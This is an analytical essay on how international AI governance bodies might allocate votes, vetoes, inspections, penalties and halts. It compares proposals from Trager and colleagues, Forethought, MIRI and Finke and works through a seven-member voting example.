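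Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organization that would certify whole countries instead of companies. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified ones and could refuse to sell them chips. The board would reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA's board does for those most advanced in nuclear technology, and would reassign the seats as capabilities changed. Other states would also need a say. The governance section sets no voting threshold. Trager and colleagues doubt whether the organization should belong to the UN, because the permanent members of the Security Council agree less about AI than about aviation or stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

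In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang supports a treaty body with the same name as the Chinese-led WAICO. States would be equal in its main assembly so that technologically advanced ones could not dominate the rest. A shared pool of computing power and a facility for evaluating frontier models would each have a separate protocol with its own voting rules. Huang doesn't specify those rules, although rivals would probably disagree most about the evaluation facility.

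Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) also left the voting shares to future work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, proposes them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow shares in the investment. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% together. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

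The United States could take most decisions alone, but major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes. Forethought argues that other countries can get most of the benefit by influencing a few decisions, and that the United States is more likely to accept a project it runs day to day.

The note's main text also requires two thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty in its appendix leaves this out, which could matter a lot. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the American share of the remaining votes would be

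52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

and the United States could take even the major decisions alone, unless the treaty counted the companies' shares in the total. The count of founders is the more reliable check on American power. It does nothing for China, which could join only as a buyer. Even if China bought all 23%, it could not block a major decision without help, since that takes more than a third of the votes.

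The project would also use technical controls to enforce its votes. Leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. A state that lost a vote could then not simply carry on with the model. This partly addresses the problem that nobody can force a great power to comply.

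*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations in total. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Either country could also veto the decisions of a technical body that tracks chips, monitors training and reviews research. Each would have this power because no such agreement would work without both countries.

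Other governments could join the MIRI agreement but would have little control over it. They could recommend amendments, which would take effect once the council's members agreed. A country like India would accept limits on its industry that two foreign governments could change without its vote. The draft allows for negotiating a larger council, but each new member would add another veto.

### Seven members and two rivals

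To see how each rule affects a pair of rivals, suppose that A and B are rivals in a body of seven members, A to G, which hold 35, 25, 15, 10, 5, 5 and 5% of the votes.

If a decision needs 66% of the vote, blocking it takes more than 34%. A can block alone, but B needs either a partner with at least 10% or two of the three smallest members. A can outvote B if C, D and two of the smallest members support A. If a decision needs 76%, blocking it takes more than 24%, so A and B can each block alone. At 75%, B would lose its veto, because the other six members hold exactly 75%.

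Raising the threshold from 66% to 76% also blocks some proposals that A and B both support. Seven members can split into supporters and opponents in 128 ways. A proposal passes in 32 of them at 66%, but in only 19 at 76%. In four of the 13 splits where it no longer passes, A had outvoted B, which is what B wanted to prevent. In the other nine, A and B both support the proposal, but it now fails because too few of the other members do.

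Founders could avoid this by keeping the 66% threshold and giving A and B a veto by name. A proposal then passes in 28 cases. A named veto is harder to defend in public, but if both rivals insist on one, it obstructs the body less than a higher threshold does.

Chamber voting changes the small members' power to block proposals. For example, rivals A and B could form one chamber and the other five members a second, with each member having one vote in its chamber. A proposal would need 66% of all votes and a majority in both chambers. A majority of two is two, so A and B would each have a veto. Any three of the other five could also block a proposal.

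| Rule | Can B block alone? | If A and B agree, the other five can block when | Splits that pass, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% of votes | no | members with 35 of their 40 points refuse | 32 |
| 76% of votes | yes | members with 25 of their 40 points refuse | 19 |
| 66%, with named vetoes for A and B | yes | members with 35 of their 40 points refuse | 28 |
| 66%, and a majority in each chamber | yes | any three refuse | 16 |
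| 66%, and no chamber with a majority against | no | any three refuse | 20 |

E, F and G gain the most from chambers, because with 15% of the votes between them they can now stop a proposal that A and B both want. B gains only if a tie in its chamber counts as a refusal. Under the Seabed Authority's usual rule, a tie lets the proposal through, so A could still outvote B.

The counts weight every split equally, but rivals often oppose each other, so proposals that both support are rarer and more valuable than the table implies. This strengthens the argument against a rule that lets those proposals fail.

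### What the votes could measure

Allocating votes in an AI body by computing power would probably keep China out. By the UN panel's estimates, the United States would have 75% of the votes and China 15%. The United States could then pass anything alone at a two-thirds threshold, and China could block alone only if the threshold were above 85%. Allocating votes by population would create the reverse problem, because China and India each have about a sixth of the world's people, while the United States has about 4%.

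A government can at least choose how much money to contribute. Curl suggests tying contributions to how much each member benefits from the organization. The International Maritime Organization uses the tonnage of each country's merchant fleet, and the WTO uses each member's share of trade. A joint research body could count researchers. If CERN did this, Italy would pay more than Germany, because it accounts for 16.1% of the personnel and Germany for 9.3%. Curl would cap contributions and might keep them separate from votes, as CERN does.

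If votes depend on how much each member invests, early investors may keep control for a long time. A reader commenting on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a proposal for wide international shareholding in AI companies, objected that it would work only if existing shareholders gave up much of their stake. Rivals might accept equal contributions with a cap, so that neither could outbid the other.

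A measure of AI capacity would also go out of date quickly. Suppose that the seven members' votes are proportional to their computing power, and that only B's computing power grows. When it has grown by 12%, A's share drops just below 34%, and A loses its veto at the 66% threshold. When it has grown by 55% in total, B's own share passes 34%, and B has the only veto.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site is 12 months. The members holding vetoes could therefore change within a year. CERN reviews its members' contributions every three years, which would be much too slow here.

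More frequent updates would keep the votes accurate, but they would also reward members for building data centres, a serious fault in a body meant to slow a race. Governments would also argue over who gets credit for chips that an American company runs in the Gulf or a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. Charging dues on the same measure would discourage members from exaggerating, though a rich government might be willing to pay for the extra votes.

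It would be simpler to give the two rivals equal votes regardless of their capacity, and to use a changing measure only for dues. A state that is ahead may see equality as a concession, but equal votes would also protect it if it fell behind.

### Scientific assessment and incident alerts

In a body like the UN panel, requiring consensus among the scientists could let one of them remove a warning. If they vote instead, a finding that passes 21 to 19 will persuade few people. Weighting votes by what each country pays would make the evidence look bought.

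A panel could also publish its report automatically unless a majority of governments objected. No single government could then suppress a finding, but governments would be voting on facts, and even a failed objection could discredit an accurate finding. It seems best for the scientists to publish the findings most of them support, with signed dissents, and for governments to vote only on the panel's members and budget.

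This works as long as the assessment has no legal effect. Finke considers a council of experts whose approval would relax limits on AI development. Governments and experts might weigh dangers such as unemployment and losing control of an AI system differently, and governments would see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty. Governments would then fight over its membership. The panel that assesses the evidence should therefore be separate from the organ that acts on it.

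Incident alerts shouldn't require a vote either. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends a system of cross-border reports and cites the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a state to warn others about an accident that could affect them. A consensus rule would let the government responsible for an AI accident block the warning. A majority or weighted vote would delay the warning with no benefit to the countries at risk.

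The weakness of an automatic duty is that the government with the most to hide decides whether an incident has happened. The body's staff could partly make up for this by issuing their own warnings based on other evidence, unless a majority of members objected within a day or two. They would need secure funding to do this. Curl reports that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare Covid-19 an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. False alarms would also be dangerous, since accusing one country's AI of attacking another could start a crisis.

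### Test standards

Civil aviation offers a good model for adopting technical standards. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. A state that can't or won't follow a standard must tell ICAO how its practice differs. Huang credits this duty with creating a habit of compliance, because other governments can see who has deviated.

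An AI body could adopt test methods in the same way. A government that did nothing would count as accepting the standard, so the body would not have to wait for dozens of parliaments or ministries to approve it. Under consensus, any member could keep an old test in force after new models had made it useless. With weighted votes, the leading developer's government could write tests that suited its own companies. A simple majority would be fast, but it could adopt standards that neither the United States nor China intended to follow.

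The aviation rule doesn't remove that last danger. An airline needs permission to land abroad, so its government has a strong reason to meet the common standard. But an AI company can sell a model over the internet, and a government with a large home market may not mind declaring that its rules differ from the standard.

Trager and colleagues would press countries to comply by making access to other markets depend on certification. They acknowledge that a few important markets could weaken the system by leaving. Certification would also no longer be purely technical, because denying a country certification would cut it off from trade. Decisions to withdraw certification should therefore meet the stricter rule for penalties, even if a smaller majority can adopt the standard.

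The founding text should allow some members to go ahead with a standard while others stay out, as in "ASEAN minus X". Every standard should also have an expiry date. If members have not replaced a test after, say, 18 months, the body could mark it as outdated and stop issuing results under it, rather than let companies advertise a pass on a test that no longer measures anything important.

### Inspections

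Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object. The MIRI draft borrows these inspections but requires its Executive Council to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

The draft has other ways to find violations, including satellites, spies and protection for whistleblowers. Each power would also run its own verification effort. But the suspected state could prevent an inspection when these sources disagreed, which is when an inspection would be most useful.

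A majority vote would not be much better, because members would vote for their friends. In the seven-member example, if inspections required 66% of the votes, A could refuse every inspection of its sites while B would depend on the goodwill of others, so B would be foolish to accept the rule. An automatic right to inspect avoids both problems but gives a rival an excuse to look for commercial or military secrets.

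The members could give each rival a fixed number of inspections a year instead of voting on each one. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 each, and neither needed the other's consent for a particular inspection. The MIRI draft already limits inspections of suspected sites to 20 a year in any country and requires the inspected country to approve the inspectors. With these protections, the consensus requirement adds little except a way for a country to block inspections of sites it wants to hide. A quota does not help if a government closes its sites altogether, as Russia did in 2022, but no voting rule would have opened them either.

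Routine checks need a different default, with a training run going ahead unless inspectors object. Under the draft, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations may start only after American and Chinese inspectors both approve it in writing. Either government could withhold approval to delay the other's medical or commercial research during a dispute over Taiwan. The inspectors could instead have a week to object, and would have to give a technical reason. Requiring approval may still be safer for runs close to the upper limit, where a mistake would be more dangerous.

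For now, inspectors would have to visit sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools international proposals depend on, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, are not yet good enough. Trager and colleagues would make inspection less intrusive by leaving companies to their national regulators and checking only whether each country's regulatory system works. That protects secrets better, but it requires rivals to trust each other's regulators.

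### Penalties and halts

In 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority for atomic energy in which no veto would protect a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes, rejected the plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that plans for an AI agency or an international monopoly face some of the same obstacles, and suggests that channeling AI development may be more feasible than restricting it.

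Baruch had good reason to oppose a veto over penalties, because an offender could use it to block its own punishment. Under the MIRI draft, the council could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement. The usual alternatives are also weak against a great power. A majority can condemn it but cannot make it comply, and weighted votes would probably give it a veto anyway.

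Automatic penalties are hard to block, but someone must still be willing to propose them. The European Union has used such penalties since 2011 for euro countries that run excessive deficits. A fine proposed by the European Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. When Spain and Portugal faced fines under this procedure in 2016, the Commission itself proposed setting them at zero.

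Trager and colleagues propose trade restrictions that would apply to an uncertified country by default, so governments would have to act to lift them rather than to impose them. To keep its own certification, each country would have to write these restrictions into its national law. This could work well against a small or medium-sized state. But restrictions on the United States or China would cut other countries off from many of the best models, and those countries might leave the system instead.

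If members can't agree on a penalty, the MIRI draft lets each of them act alone. As a last resort, it permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities. The council reviews these actions, but again by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike. A deadlock in the council could therefore end in war. The threat of attack is meant to deter violations and might well do so, but the rule would be very dangerous between two nuclear powers that disagreed about the evidence.

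A temporary halt to one training run is a more modest measure that rivals might accept without a vote. The draft lets the technical body order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities, but the government of the country where the run is taking place could apparently veto the order. If neither rival could veto a pause for the first 30 days, both would have time to examine the model. The pause would lapse if they still disagreed. One side's inspectors could invent a concern to delay a competitor, so the body's own staff, not either government, should have to issue the order.

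For a general halt, the main question is whether members vote to keep it or to end it. Suppose the seven members have a halt in force and a 76% voting threshold. Either A or B can end the halt alone if it expires without a vote to renew it, but can keep it in force alone if it continues until members vote to lift it. The MIRI draft uses the second arrangement, with a halt of unlimited duration that members can relax by consensus.

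Finke recommends a halt of fixed length, after which a new organization would set conditions for safe development. A fixed end is easier to verify and to accept, but Finke notes that companies expecting it might use the halt to prepare for a rapid restart and then lobby against renewal. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse. If advanced AI threatens everyone's survival, ending a halt too early is the greater danger. But a government that doubts this will see a trap in a halt that its rival can prolong indefinitely.

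### Between meetings and in a deadlock

Ministers who meet once a year can't respond to an AI emergency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes joint procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting deployment, with the WHO's emergency committee as a model. The committee is a useful model for acting quickly, but it only advises the director-general, who makes the decision. In July 2022 the director-general declared mpox an emergency although nine of the 15 committee members opposed it. The declaration let the WHO issue recommendations, which governments were free to ignore. A halt would need more legal force, and the AI body's members would want more control over whoever could order it.

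Under the MIRI draft, the director-general can change the limits on computing power or research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. The draft doesn't specify whether the director-general may then issue the same change again. If that is allowed, repeated orders could become permanent policy. If it isn't, one reluctant government only has to wait a month for the change to expire.

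Other deadlines in the draft are even shorter. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the articles on inspections and disputes set no deadline for the council itself, so a member could stall its decision. A rule that silence for 48 hours counts as consent would close this gap by forcing an objecting government to refuse openly.

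If members miss a decision altogether, the founding text determines who benefits.

| Decision that members fail to take | What happens then | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| next year's budget | last year's budget continues | members that want no new tasks |
| a new test standard | the old one stays in force | developers whose models pass the old test |
| a change to a fixed limit on training | the limit stays, but better methods weaken it | members that want to build more capable models |
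| a change to a limit that falls every year | the limit keeps tightening | members that want slower development |
| renewal of a halt | development resumes | the member best prepared to restart |
| the end of a halt | the halt continues | members that fear falling further behind |

The two rows on training limits show that leaving a rule unchanged can weaken it. According to the MIRI draft, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would be as effective after two years as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations is today, so a deadlock over lowering the limit would gradually undo the ban. The draft would restrict research to slow the trend, but the founders could also write in an automatic yearly cut to the limit, which members would have to vote to stop.

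An automatic cut based on a bad estimate of progress could stifle harmless uses. Members could limit the damage by setting a floor and reviewing the rate every year. The answer is easier for budgets. If the EU's institutions miss their budget deadline, spending continues month by month at roughly the previous year's level, so no government can close an agency by refusing to vote.

Any member that dislikes the default can also leave. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and is expected to give up its large clusters of AI chips, which a great power would almost certainly refuse. Finke recommends four months, because a country outside the agreement could build a competing data centre in about that time, and members would not want to stay bound while it caught up. A shorter notice period makes joining easier but leaves the remaining members less time to respond.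 Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so even four months could use up more than half that lead.
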